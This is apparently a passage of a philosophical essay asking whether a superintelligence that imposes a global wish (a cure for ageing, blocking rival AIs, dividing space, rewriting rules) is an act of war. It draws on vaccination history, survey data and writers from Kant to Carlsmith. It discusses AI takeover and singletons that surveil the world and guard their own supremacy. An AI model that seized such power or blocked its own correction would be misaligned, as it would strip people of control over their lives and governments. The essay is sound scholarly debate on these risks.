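In *Intimidation, coercion and resistance in the final stages of the South Asian Smallpox Eradication Campaign* (1995), the historian Paul Greenough reviewed episodes between 1973 and 1975 in which American physicians working for the World Health Organization intimidated local health officials and resorted to coercion. Their methods contained the disease in the short run but caused resentment among health professionals and the public, and Greenough thought they might have made people more hostile to later vaccination campaigns.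 Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* mentions a 1975 case in Bihar, India, when health officials brought police to a tribal person's house. It adds that coerced vaccination was not common in South Asia or worldwide.

In *Considering the "public" in public health*, a study of resistance to the smallpox campaign in India, Juran, Trivedi and Kolivras (2017) accept that the campaign eradicated a global killer, but argue that it stripped individuals of human rights through forcible vaccination and quarantine. They link much of the resistance to social, cultural and religious beliefs. Many Hindus associated smallpox with the goddess Shitala, and a person who saw the disease as her visit could regard the vaccine as an affront even if it saved his life. He was medically better off but may not have been by his own standards, though Harsanyi would have asked what he would want if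 he understood the virus.

Mill's principle might justify some of the force, because smallpox spreads and an unvaccinated person can endanger others. That defence depends on protecting others, so it would fail if the vaccine helped only the person who received it. Someone who wanted to force a cure for ageing on people could not use the same defence, because ageing is not contagious.

Some of the hostility to vaccination has targeted those offering it. During a 1958 smallpox epidemic in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, 30 million people received vaccinations and another 20,000 died of the disease. Greenough records that hostile journalists questioned the deeper motives of the American epidemiologists who had come to help.

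Militants in Pakistan have killed many polio vaccinators and police guards since 2012. That year, commanders in Waziristan, near the Afghan border, banned vaccination in protest against American drone strikes, a grievance unrelated to whether the vaccine worked. They could also point to the sham hepatitis vaccination drive that the CIA had used in 2011 in its search for Osama bin Laden. Most Pakistani parents still accept the polio vaccine for their children. The killings show that a good thing can meet armed resistance because of who is behind it. But they took place in a region already at war, and they don't show that the vaccine alone would have led anyone to fight.

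A wish to end ageing would probably not have universal support, even though ageing kills far more people than smallpox or polio ever did. Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) asked American adults about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Most respondents, 56 per cent, said they would not want the treatments themselves, yet 68 per cent thought most other people would. A builder who relied on that common impression would have misjudged what the majority wanted.

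An opt-out would satisfy many of the 56 per cent, since they were speaking about their own lives. But Pew Research Center also asked about the effect on society, and 51 per cent said the treatments would be a bad thing, while 41 per cent said they would be good. An opt-out would do less for that 51 per cent, who may object to their neighbours taking the treatment even if they can decline it themselves.

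About two-thirds of respondents expected that only the wealthy would have access to the treatments, and similar numbers thought that longer lives would strain natural resources and that scientists would offer the treatments before fully understanding them. A superintelligence might remove these worries by making the treatments safe and free and by producing more of whatever ran short. But 58 per cent considered the treatments "fundamentally unnatural", and making them safer or cheaper would not remove that objection.

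These answers are weak evidence about how people would respond to a real cure. The survey covered one country and is thirteen years old. Before the interview, 54 per cent of respondents had heard nothing about radical life extension, so many were giving a first reaction. Pew also asked about living to 120, which is well short of ending ageing. But premise 2 requires only one objector. Even if nine in ten opponents changed their minds after seeing the treatment work, about one American adult in twenty would still think it bad for society.

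It doesn't follow that the treatment would injure them. If a woman of eighty takes it and her neighbour disapproves, she hasn't taken any decision away from him, just as she wouldn't by painting her walls a colour he disliked. The people whom officials vaccinated by force have a much stronger complaint, because someone else made a decision about their bodies. Some of that force may have been justified, but it needed a justification, and the woman's choice doesn't need one just because her neighbour disapproves. Objection alone therefore doesn't establish premise 4. Defending it requires showing that a benign wish takes away something the objectors had a claim to, such as their say over their own lives or their government.

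Objecting to something is also much less serious than fighting over it. Someone who thinks longer lives are bad for society can refuse the treatment, complain about it and vote against it. A nuclear-armed government that expected its share of world power to fall from 40 per cent to 4 would have much more to lose, and the means to fight.

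## Wishes meant to leave everyone alone

A builder who wants to avoid making enemies could wish for as little as possible. Ending ageing or doubling everyone's wealth would change things that governments care about, but a smaller wish might give them nothing to fight over. One such wish would refute the unnamed commenter's guess that every global wish amounts to a declaration of war.

Five wishes are obvious candidates: do nothing, offer a cure that anyone may refuse, only prevent other superintelligences, divide up whatever nobody owns yet, or change a few background rules and then vanish. For each, we can ask who loses an outcome they wanted, who loses power, who could decline, and whether anyone could undo it later.

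### Doing nothing

Yudkowsky asked his question about unlimited power, which Hanson answered with the story of the ring, in "Not Taking Over the World", a post in their book. He considered the reply "I will do nothing", which he called the null action, and objected that this is also a choice. He cited the argument, attributed to Epicurus, that a God who can prevent evil but won't is malevolent. Someone who could cure every sick person but doesn't has, in a way, decided to leave them sick.

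But Yudkowsky took back part of the objection. He thought that a person who does nothing because he doesn't trust himself not to destroy the world has done the right thing, and that murderers would still be responsible for their own murders. He also granted that calling inaction a takeover of the world "seems to stretch the ordinary meaning of the phrase".

Many moral philosophers separate doing harm from allowing it. A man who pushes a stranger into a lake to drown does harm, while a passer-by who fails to pull the stranger out allows it. James Rachels argued in 1975 that this difference has no moral weight of its own. He imagined two men who each stand to inherit if a six-year-old cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man hardly seems better than the first. But both men wanted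 the boy dead, and someone who leaves a superintelligence idle for fear of his own mistakes doesn't want anyone dead. If allowing a death were always as bad as causing one, it would also be acceptable for a surgeon to kill a healthy visitor to save two patients who needed organs, and few people accept that.

An idle superintelligence might therefore be a terrible waste without attacking anybody. If letting people die counted as war against them, rich countries would already be at war with every poor country whose sick they could afford to treat.

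Doing nothing still fails as a counterexample because it isn't a wish for the whole world. Elections, wars and AI research would all go on as before. The inaction might not last either, since another project could build an AI that does intervene the following year. Making it permanent would be a different wish, because the builder would have to stop everyone else from building such an AI.

Hanson advises a ring-holder to make no sudden moves, which amounts to doing nothing for a while. Waiting would also do harm, because roughly 60 million people die each year, and a ring-holder who thought for a year before acting could have saved some of them. He might still be right to wait if a hasty mistake could kill everyone.

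### A cure that people can refuse

Suppose a superintelligence invents a pill that stops ageing, gives it free to anyone who asks, and does nothing else. People can decline the pill for themselves, but governments can't decline it for their citizens, because a pill they could stop at the border would no longer reach everyone who asks for it.

Such an offer looks harmless. If you don't want an extra option, you can ignore it and be no worse off, and if you do want it, you gain. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin thought this reasoning was false. (He is not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about external preferences.)

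The philosopher David Velleman goes through the cases in *Against the Right to Die*, beginning with one from the economist Thomas Schelling. A union leader whose members refuse to accept a pay cut is in a strong bargaining position, because the employer knows the leader can't offer one. If the members authorise him to accept a cut, the employer may hold out for it. The leader must then take the cut or call a strike, and either leaves him worse off than if he had never had the authority.

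Dworkin's example is a night cashier who would rather not be able to open the safe, because he knows, as robbers do, that he would open it at gunpoint. Velleman adds the example of a dinner invitation. Before you invite me, I am absent from your table by default. Once you invite me, I can stay away only by refusing. I may sensibly accept while wishing that you hadn't asked.

Velleman uses these cases to argue against giving patients a right to euthanasia. A patient who has that option can no longer stay alive by default, and the people around him may expect him to justify his existence. A cure for ageing would create the reverse problem. A man of ninety who is dying of old age doesn't have to explain himself today, but once the cure exists, he is dying because he declined it, and his daughter can ask why he is leaving her. He may take it for her sake, and that may be his best choice, but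 he might have preferred to die as his father did, when nobody could have asked. Velleman also points out that asking someone whether he wants an option often does the same damage as offering it. If the superintelligence asked the man whether he wanted to have the choice and he said no, his daughter could ask him why.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Harmful Options*. He imagined a devil who makes someone's life miserable by offering deals that the person never accepts. He also imagined a computer game with an always-visible corridor that bypasses every enemy and leads straight to the goal. A player who refuses to use the corridor may still enjoy the game less. Yudkowsky also drew on the psychologist Barry Schwartz's work on how having more choices can make people less happy. A reader later pointed to research that found no significant effect of this kind. But that research is about having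 many options, and the cashier's trouble comes from a single option, so it doesn't count against Dworkin.

These burdens are real, but they only weakly support premise 4, the claim that settling things by irresistible power is hostile in the way war is. An offer can be awkward without being hostile, as a dinner invitation sometimes is. Most people who would rather the pill not be offered would be asking millions of others to die so that they could avoid an uncomfortable conversation.

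The right to refuse the pill is less help to people who care who else takes it. Stalin died in March 1953, and later that month his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. With a pill against ageing, he might have ruled for much longer, and a prisoner's right to refuse the pill would not have stopped Stalin from taking it. The superintelligence could refuse to supply dictators, but it would then have to decide who counted as one, and so would be helping to choose governments.

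### Preventing other superintelligences

A builder could give the machine the single task of stopping anyone from building another superintelligence. Advocates of a *pivotal act*, a decisive action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one, have something like this in mind. The machine would not cure or govern anyone, and most people might never notice it.

A country with no AI project could gain from this, since it would no longer have to fear what other countries might build. A country whose project was a year from success would lose the chance to finish it. Sick people would lose the cures that a second, more generous superintelligence could have given them.

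The closest existing law is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which five states keep their nuclear weapons and the other members promise not to acquire any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. All four now have nuclear weapons. A machine that had to succeed could not let anyone stay out or leave. It would need to find and stop hidden projects in every country, which would probably require watching a great many computers. If it bombed a laboratory abroad on a state's behalf, that would be aggression under the UN definition. If it quietly made the laboratory's chips fail, nobody would die, but the laboratory's government would learn that a foreign machine could reach inside its borders at any time.

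In "Not Taking Over the World", Yudkowsky wrote that someone with unlimited power can't justify monitoring or restraining others by saying they might rebel, and that if he does it anyway, he is simply a tyrant who enjoys power. A real machine would have limits, and monitoring people might be its only way of finding a hidden project. That could justify the monitoring, but the people it watched would have to accept without proof that the machine had those limits.

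The builders could add an expiry date, or a rule that the machine shuts down if enough people vote to stop it. Either would make the wish easier to undo, but the builders would still choose the date, or decide who votes and how many votes are enough.

### Dividing what nobody owns

A wish seems more likely to take nothing from anyone if it concerns only unowned things. The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars, or about twelve for each person alive. A superintelligence could give every person an equal share, protect it against everyone else, and leave all existing property on Earth as it is. Locke thought that people could take unclaimed land by working it, at least where "enough, and as good" remained for others. Equal shares arguably respect that condition better than a race to claim the stars would.

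An equal division of space could still leave people with less than they expected, even though they never owned any of it. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population but carries out more than half of the world's rocket launches to orbit, so its government might reasonably have expected Americans to end up with more than 4 per cent of space. India, with nearly 18 per cent of the world's people, would do far better from an equal division than from a race to claim space. Others would object to any division. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space and describes its exploration and use as "the province of all mankind", and some people think we should leave the stars alone.

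The superintelligence would also have to decide whether to set aside shares for people who don't exist yet. If only those alive on the day of the division receive a share, a child born the next morning depends on what her parents give her. If the superintelligence does set shares aside, it has to decide how many future people to provide for, and countries that expect many births will want a different answer from those that expect few.

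Anyone could give away his own share, but nobody could opt out of the arrangement, because the machine would still protect everyone else's share from him. If people may sell their shares, a few buyers could end up with most of the galaxy. If selling is forbidden, the machine will sometimes block a trade that both parties want, as a planner would by forbidding Prude and Lewd to sign their contract. The machine can never shut down, because the shares need protection for as long as they exist.

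### Changing a few rules and leaving

Yudkowsky himself pictures the superintelligence retiring once the world works by better rules. His essay *Free to Optimize* suggests why rules might be better than constant help. When a much stronger agent helps a weaker one, a good outcome may no longer depend on the weaker agent's own choices, or the weaker agent may rely on the help so heavily that he stops using his own strength. A rule that applies to everyone and otherwise leaves them alone might avoid both dangers.

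Suppose the new rule is that no weapon can injure anyone who hasn't agreed to it. A bullet fired at an unwilling person stops an inch from the skin, and no government can opt out. Almost everyone would be safer. But an army that can't hurt anybody can't conquer a neighbour, put down a revolt or threaten to do either. Northland, the poor and heavily armed state, would keep only the power that came from its wealth, and its share would fall from 40 per cent to about 14.

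People don't resent gravity, whose strength nobody chose, but they might if they learned that a small team in California had set it. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, one reader asked who would decide on Yudkowsky's better rules, or on the process by which the AI arrived at them. The reader answered that the programmers would, and that they were a very small group to be changing the fate of the whole human race. Yudkowsky agreed that a few people, himself included, shouldn't pick the rules, but that leaves this proposal with nobody to pick them.

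In the same thread, he rejected the idea that choosing not to control people is a way of controlling them. He wrote that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. Another commenter replied that Washington had personally crushed the Whiskey Rebellion, a revolt by farmers against a federal tax on whiskey. Both had a point, since Washington gave up office in 1797 when he could have kept it, which a tyrant wouldn't do, but the farmers still had to obey the rules he left behind.

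But Americans could change those rules, and they have amended their Constitution 27 times. If a superintelligence rewrote the rules of the world and then vanished, people would be free of a ruler, but there might be nobody left strong enough to undo a mistake in the rules. It could leave a procedure for amending them, but it would first have to decide how many people must agree to an amendment.

The table compares the five wishes.

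| Wish | Who loses a wanted outcome | Who loses power | Who could decline | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | People it could have helped | Nobody, while it stays idle | There is nothing to decline | Yes, by using the machine |
| Offer a cure | People who needed someone else to age | Heirs, successors, governments that wanted a ban | Each person, for himself | Partly: people can stop taking it |
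| Prevent other superintelligences | People another one would have helped | Every rival project | Nobody | Only if the builders allow for it |
| Divide unclaimed resources | People who wanted them left in common | Whoever was ahead in the race | Each person, for his own share | Hardly, once people have settled there |
| Change rules and vanish | People who relied on the old rules | Anyone whose power the new rules remove | Nobody | Perhaps not |

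The cure for ageing comes closest to a counterexample. It decides something for everyone, since they all now live in a world where ageing is optional, but it forces no one to take the treatment. Someone who merely dislikes the offer has only a slight complaint. A dictator's prisoner has a serious one, though mainly against the dictator. The remaining objection is that the machine offering the cure could do much more than hand out pills, and some people would call that power a threat however little the machine used it.

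### Better or worse than what?

Whether someone loses by a wish depends on which outcome it is compared with. Suppose Eastland, a state whose own superintelligence project was a close second, lives under the machine that only prevents other superintelligences. Its government scores each outcome from 0 to 100 by its own standards and gives this one 55.

| Compared with | Eastland's score for that outcome | Gain or loss under the machine |
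|---|---|---|
| The world before the machine | 50 | +5 |
| A future in which nobody builds a superintelligence | 60 | −5 |
| A future run by a hostile rival's superintelligence | 10 | +45 |
| A future run by Eastland's own superintelligence | 90 | −35 |

The numbers are invented, but all four differences can hold at once. The builder can honestly tell Eastland that it is better off than before and far better off than it might have been, and Eastland can answer, just as honestly, that it has lost a great deal because of the builder.

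The past is a poor standard by itself. If an accountant diverts your pay rise before it reaches you, you are no poorer than last month, but he has still robbed you. A future without any superintelligence seems a fairer standard, but Eastland, like Ann, may never have had that option.

Hanson's test for taking the ring of power is whether he would use it better than the next person, which relies on the third comparison. This test is sensible when somebody really is about to grab the ring. It is less convincing as a justification to the people who lose by it, just as a burglar can't excuse himself by showing that a worse burglar was on the way. Hanson didn't offer the test as a justification to them.

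Another problem with his test is that everyone around the pedestal can pass it. Suppose each of the twelve expects to do 80 points' worth of good with the ring and expects any of the others to do 30. Each then concludes that he should grab it, because the world would lose 50 points if anyone else did. Hanson would grab it only if no deal was possible and someone else was about to take it, but anyone who steps forward gives the others reason to believe that someone is about to take it, and probably that no deal is possible. A builder who says that a worse project was about to succeed may be right, but the people running that project may have been hurrying because of him.

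The fourth comparison separates the moral claim from the prediction of a fight. Eastland has lost the chance to decide the future for everyone, which it valued at 35 points. It probably had no right to that chance, since nobody else had agreed to let it decide, so the loss counts for little as a moral complaint against the builder. But a government choosing whether to attack will consider what it expects to lose, whether or not it had a right to it. Making the wish smaller doesn't reduce this reason to attack, because Eastland loses the same chance whether the machine only prevents rivals or remakes the world.

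## Whether a single supreme decision-maker is a threat in itself

A superintelligence that did nothing but give everyone a pill against ageing would still have the power to do far more. Premise 3 is that guaranteeing a wish requires this kind of power, and premise 4 is that using it to settle things over people's objections is hostile in the way war is. If merely holding the power is hostile, choosing a kinder or smaller wish does not avoid the hostility. But some forms of supreme authority leave people able to take the power back.

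### Kinds of singleton

According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), any singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and who gets which territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligence that nobody could thwart all fit this description.

Bostrom also includes arrangements with no ruler. If every advanced culture came to share the same basic values, those cultures and their values would together count as a single agency. A moral code that told its followers to favour one another might also count. Once enough people followed it and could see who didn't, the rest would find it in their interest to join.

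These arrangements differ in what people could do if they objected.

| Singleton | Who holds the force | What one objector can do | What most people can do together |
|---|---|---|---|
| World dictatorship | The dictator's army and police | Very little | Revolt, if the army changes sides |
| Democratic world republic | A government that voters choose | Campaign and vote | Replace the government |
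| Self-enforcing moral code | Everyone who follows it | Break the code and lose other people's favour | Abandon the code |
| Shared values | Everyone | Nobody objects to the values | Change their minds |
| Superintelligence | The machine | Whatever the machine allows | Whatever the machine allows |

Premise 3, that objectors cannot resist, could mean that no single objector can, or that all of them together can't. A democratic government has the first kind of power over its citizens. A Dane who refuses to pay his taxes will lose to the Danish state, but few people would say that Denmark is at war with him, and if enough Danes want a lower tax, they can have one. A world republic would likewise be able to overrule any one person who objected to it. A superintelligence could have the second kind of power, which would let it overrule all the objectors even if they acted together.

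Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that people would hardly notice, because it only enforced a few background conditions such as security. They would have less reason to get rid of it, but they would be no more able to do so.

### The case for having one

In "Singletons Rule OK" (30 November 2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the future he found abhorrent was the one without a singleton. He argued that if many agents can all attack one another, they will each devote a lot of resources to defence and deterrence. A reader objected in the comments that a tropical rainforest is full of competitors and looks peaceful. The reply was that bark is armour against insects, and that trees have trunks because they must lift their leaves above their neighbours'. If the trees could all coordinate to stay short, they would get the same light without the trunks.

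Yudkowsky also expected that a race would burn resources everyone could have shared, an idea from a 1998 paper by Hanson. Suppose two projects are racing to settle 100 unclaimed stars. Travelling slowly burns a tenth of each star's energy, and travelling fast burns four-tenths. If both travel at the same speed, they get 50 stars each, but if only one goes fast, it gets 90. These figures are invented, and the table shows how much energy each project has left, in units of one star's original energy.

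| | Second project slow | Second project fast |
|---|---|---|
| First project slow | 45 each | First 9, second 54 |
| First project fast | First 54, second 9 | 30 each |

Going fast is better for each project whatever the other does, so they end up with 30 each when they could have had 45.

A singleton could forbid the race, but an enforceable treaty would work too, since both projects would gain from it. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) is fairly optimistic about solving problems of this kind by agreement. He is more worried about "locust-like" agents, which only want to spread and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent has no other use for the energy it would save by travelling slowly, so there is nothing to offer it. Somebody would have to stop these agents from arising or growing strong, and Carlsmith finds that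 degree of control frightening, though he still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of it.

He is less sure how bad a world of such agents would be. They would have to be intelligent and inventive to outcompete each other, and they might be conscious. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a talk, describes a world of trillions of AIs as underexplored, whereas people have at least a rough idea of how a singleton would come about. Yudkowsky may be right about where unrestrained competition leads, but he was comparing the kind of singleton he wanted with an alternative that nobody had studied closely.

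His remaining argument is that a future that reliably prevents slavery or child abuse must have some way of stopping people from doing certain things with their own computers. As an example, he imagined a serial killer's descendant who owns a star-powered computer and uses it to torture a vast population of captive minds.

A commenter called Russell proposed that a hundred concerned neighbours could point lasers at the torturer to force him to stop. Yudkowsky asked how they would know what he was doing, since the suffering would not be visible from outside. Russell answered that a healthy society could check roughly what everyone's resources were used for, and that nobody could build such a place without subcontractors who might talk. Carl Shulman pointed out that neighbours who share and enforce a moral code are themselves a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Russell replied that in that case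 we already live in a singleton, and he didn't think anyone would object to keeping it.

Their exchange shows that little of Yudkowsky's argument depends on a single machine. He wrote that a satisfactory future needs certain stable global properties, "if not a singleton". Neighbours with lasers could provide some of these properties, but they would have to inspect each other's computers about as thoroughly as a singleton would.

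Yudkowsky's fallback was a constitution, in case minds turned out unable to improve themselves quickly enough to take over. People running as software would set up an operating system for the world, and a majority vote would control its root account, which can change anything. This is close to the world republic in the table. It leaves power with the people it governs, but a majority can abuse that power. The seven most populous countries have just over half of the world's people, so if each voted as a bloc, they could together outvote everyone else. Yudkowsky also mentioned a threshold of 80 per cent, which would protect minorities better but would let India and Indonesia together stop everyone else from correcting a mistake.

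Shulman added that people who are unsure what is right have a reason to prefer a singleton, because it can dissolve itself if it turns out to be a mistake, while nobody can recall a wave of colonists who copy themselves as they spread. This is a good argument from the singleton's point of view, but the people under it can undo the arrangement only if the singleton agrees to dissolve itself. Bostrom thinks that sufficiently good surveillance and other security technology could make a singleton permanent.

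### Absolute power and universal monarchy

A commenter named Chris wrote that any government with absolute power terrified him, no matter how people controlled it. He thought that such power would corrupt a single ruler absolutely, as Lord Acton warned, that members of a ruling group would fight each other for it, and that even a democracy could rush into disaster. He therefore preferred rival powers, even with many casualties, because there would be periods when nobody controlled everything. Under a single supreme decision-maker, he expected a tyrant to seize control eventually, leaving little hope of freedom.

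Yudkowsky replied that Acton was talking about humans, who evolved to enjoy power and to find excuses for keeping it. He argued that an AI wouldn't have these tendencies unless its builders put them there, but admitted that trusting the humans who set it up was not simple. His reply answers the fear that the AI would become corrupt, but not the fear that somebody would corrupt it before switching it on, or that it would be wrong from the start.

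Bostrom lists what normally limits the damage when a single state goes bad: other states may overtake or invade it, its people can emigrate, useful inventions arrive from abroad, and reformers can point to a better-run neighbour. A bad singleton lacks these checks because it has no neighbours. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, but that safeguard lasts only while the singleton stays good.

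Immanuel Kant had raised a similar worry in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred many independent states, though always close to war, to one power that had outgrown the others and absorbed them into a universal monarchy. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that the result is a soulless despotism, which he called the graveyard of freedom, and finally anarchy. Kant wanted a peace that rested on a balance of vigorous, competing powers.

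Kant's point about distance applies to human officials. A superintelligence could enforce a rule equally well at any distance, so the despotism he predicted would be less likely to collapse into anarchy.

Kant did not object to a common authority as such. He held that a man who lives near me without any law over us both threatens me even if he does nothing, so I may make him either join me under a common law or leave the neighbourhood. In the 1780s he said the same about states. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that he later distinguished the two cases. Individuals without a state have no legal order to lose, so even a bad state is an improvement for them. A state's citizens already have laws, which the strongest power could destroy by forcing its terms on everyone.

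On Kleingeld's reading, Kant kept a world republic as the ideal but denied that anyone may force unwilling states into it, even when their people would benefit. Those people may want to be rid of their despot without wanting to join a particular federation on someone else's terms, and deciding for them is paternalism. Kleingeld mentions revolutionary France, the Soviet Union and the United States as powers that tried and failed to impose their own kind of republic or democracy on others.

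On this reading, Kant's view counts strongly against a company that puts everyone under the rule of its AI for their own good, but not against the same AI if the world's states agree to its rule.

### The kind master and the gentle giant

The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that power can wrong people even when its holder is kind. Pettit gives the example of a slave whose good-natured master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Pettit calls this *domination*, and he holds that a person is unfree whenever somebody else can interfere in his choices at will, even if that person never does. On this view, a government can interfere with its citizens without dominating them, provided that they share control over what it does.

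Pettit later defended the idea by arguing that if a master's goodwill were enough to make a slave free, a slave could become free by charming his master. That seems wrong, because a man who has to charm somebody to live as he wants is unfree.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who define freedom as the absence of prevention, think they can explain this without Pettit's account. They measure a person's freedom by which combinations of actions others would stop him from performing. A slave may be able to go to the market or to insult his master, but not both, because a master he insulted would stop him from going. Having to flatter his master therefore already reduces his freedom by their measure. The measure depends on how likely others are to interfere, and most masters, even cheerful ones, are quite likely to interfere with a slave who stops deferring to them.

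In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), Kramer uses the example of a gentle giant to test the difference between his view of freedom and Pettit's. The giant is so strong and intelligent that he could easily make himself ruler of the community he was born into, but he hates the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks it absurd to say that the villagers are less free because of him, provided that he really is very unlikely to come back and rule them. Pettit's account seems to imply that he dominates them even while he lives alone.

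Thomas Simpson raised the wider objection in 2017 that if mere capacity is enough for domination, everyone is already dominated, since a large enough group of our neighbours could always band together and do what they liked to us. Pettit can answer that an unorganised crowd is not an agent and has no will for us to depend on. This answer doesn't apply to a superintelligence, which can act at once without persuading anybody.

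If the machine with the pills came with a proof that it would never do anything else, and mathematicians in every country had checked it, Carter and Kramer could say that the machine takes away nobody's freedom. It would be even safer than the giant, who might get lonely and change his mind. Nobody has produced such a proof for any capable AI.

Pettit's verdict is harder to work out. The machine resembles the kind master in that it would succeed if it tried to rule, and nobody under it controls it. But a master's kindness is dangerous to rely on because he can change his mind, and this machine can't, so flattering it would be pointless. If its fixed goal means that it has no choice, Pettit could treat it as part of the natural world, which limits people without dominating them. The domination would then have occurred earlier, when its builders could still decide what everyone else would live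 under.

The two accounts differ more clearly on how to make the machine acceptable. Carter and Kramer would want good evidence about what it will do. Pettit would want the people under it to control it, for example through a vote that can change its goal. Such a vote could make things worse by Carter and Kramer's standard, because a majority might use it to turn a harmless machine against a minority. But a harmless machine that nobody can vote on is, for Pettit, at best something its builders imposed once and for all.

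Without a proof, even a small risk matters. If a machine had one chance in a thousand each year of turning on people, the chance of it doing so would be about 10 per cent within a century and 63 per cent within a thousand years. At those odds, Carter and Kramer would agree with Pettit that people are less free, without relying on the concept of domination.

### Boundaries

Carlsmith's essay "When 'yang' goes wrong", part of his 2024 series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", is about the desire to control everything in order to keep it safe. It discusses the writer Scott Alexander's argument that competition will gradually destroy everything people value unless somebody puts a "Gardener" in charge of the whole universe. Alexander had admitted that with such a central authority "you risk Stalin".

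Carlsmith is sympathetic to much of Yudkowsky's thinking but finds something odd in its most abstract form, which treats agents as values plus an amount of power and assumes they all try to get more power. On this view, an AI that seizes control and kills everyone is doing what any agent would do, but with the wrong values. Most people who hear that Bob is trying to gain power over everyone become suspicious before they know what he wants it for, and hearing that he means to do good doesn't reassure them much. History gives them reasons for this suspicion. Carlsmith also thinks there is a very large difference between someone who would accept power if it came with no ethical problems and someone who is trying to become dictator. In another essay, Carlsmith considers the complaint that AI alignment, the effort to give AIs the right goals, itself aims at too much control over the values of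 the future.

As an alternative, Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* contrasts Clippy, an AI that wants only paperclips, with humans who also love them but obey the law, keep their promises and fill their own garages with paperclips. Because they are clever and work hard, these humans grow richer until they are more powerful than everyone else combined. They never harm anybody, and every trade they make is voluntary and leaves the other side better off. People who want other things keep large, secure territories, but most of the galaxies end up as paperclips.

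Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from killing people and taking what they have, since distant galaxies don't belong to us. People could compete with the paperclip lovers for unclaimed stars, but they would not have the excuse for violence that they have against an invader, and if they attacked, they would be the aggressors. The paperclip lovers gain their power without wronging anyone, even though their goal is worthless, while the builder of a benign superintelligence may gain power by ignoring everyone's refusal, even if the goal is excellent.

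The example works because Carlsmith stipulates that the group will keep respecting other people's boundaries after it becomes dominant. In the comments on *Being nicer than Clippy*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes collected reasons to doubt that such restraint would last, without firmly endorsing them. An agent that respects boundaries only when it has to may outcompete one that always does. Tiny machines that ignore boundaries may be easier to build than defences against them. And an AI that wants allies can make copies of itself, so it doesn't have to treat anyone well to get them.

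Another commenter, tailcalled, doubted that anyone could say which boundaries count. Parents tell children what to eat, send them to school and have them vaccinated. We distinguish this from abuse by asking what harms the child, but that question is fiercely disputed in politics. An AI whose job was to protect boundaries would also encourage people to claim a violation whenever they wanted something. These problems are serious for anyone writing the AI's rules, but less serious for Carlsmith's main point, because people can be unsure exactly where a boundary lies and still recognise a clear violation, such as burning down a neighbour's house.

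The cryptographer Wei Dai argued in the same thread that programmers who keep the power to themselves "invite a lot of conflict", because other people won't trust them to stay uncorrupted or to share the power later. He thought the programmers should distrust themselves too, since individuals and small groups who try to settle moral questions on their own tend to become wildly overconfident. Both reasons apply equally to well-meaning and selfish programmers.

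### The goal, the power and how someone got it

In 2008, Hanson worried mostly about how a singleton would come into being. He told Yudkowsky that people might well want one if they could choose what kind, but that he was wary of the total war that creating it might require. Bostrom makes a similar point about anyone who tries to create a singleton by force while others are still strong, though he adds that trying to prevent one can have drawbacks too.

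The machine with the pills could come about in two ways. In one, every state ratifies a treaty after years of public argument, and an international body then builds the machine. In the other, a company switches on an identical machine without telling anyone. In both cases, the machine has the same goal and could defeat any army. But only the company has taken power over people who never agreed to it. So neither the goal nor the power can be what makes the company's act hostile, because the treaty machine has both.

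The treaty doesn't settle the matter permanently, though, because people born after the launch never agreed to it. Children born under a national constitution never agreed to that either, but they can amend it when they grow up. If nobody can ever change or remove the machine, the parents who accepted it have given away a power that partly belonged to their children.

How much people stand to lose still depends on the goal. Nobody would forgive the company for a paperclip machine, but many might be grateful for the pills. Some of those grateful people would also ask what gave the company the right.

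Premise 4 is therefore most convincing when a builder takes, without asking, a power that everyone else together could never take back. It is much weaker if the company includes a switch that lets any thirty governments turn the machine off. The company would still have acted without permission, but others could take its power away. Those governments could also stop the pills, so the wish would no longer be certain to come true.

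## Coherent extrapolated volition, the Friendly AI answer

A company that switches on a superintelligence without asking anyone takes power over people who never agreed to it. Yudkowsky's answer was to have the machine work out what those people would want if they understood matters better, and then do that. He proposed this idea, usually abbreviated CEV, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), four years before Hanson's remark.

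The first three premises still hold under CEV. It is a global wish, somebody may object to its results, and the machine would be too strong to resist. Yudkowsky wanted the wish to be fair to everyone, which bears on premise 4, and to give nobody a reason to fight over it, which bears on premise 5.

### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but his helper knows it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but wouldn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would decide after a change such as learning this fact.

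In CEV the AI extrapolates what everybody would want if four things about them were different. The first is that they *knew more*, as in Fred's case. The second is that they *thought faster*, which also covers thinking better. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see, after another week's thought, that three ropes and a teddy bear would do.

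The third change is to imagine that we *were more the people we wished we were*. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred of Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI doesn't count the murder as part of his volition.

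The last condition is that people *had grown up farther together*. We form many of our beliefs by talking to others, so the AI should not model the person each of us would become if we made all our decisions alone.

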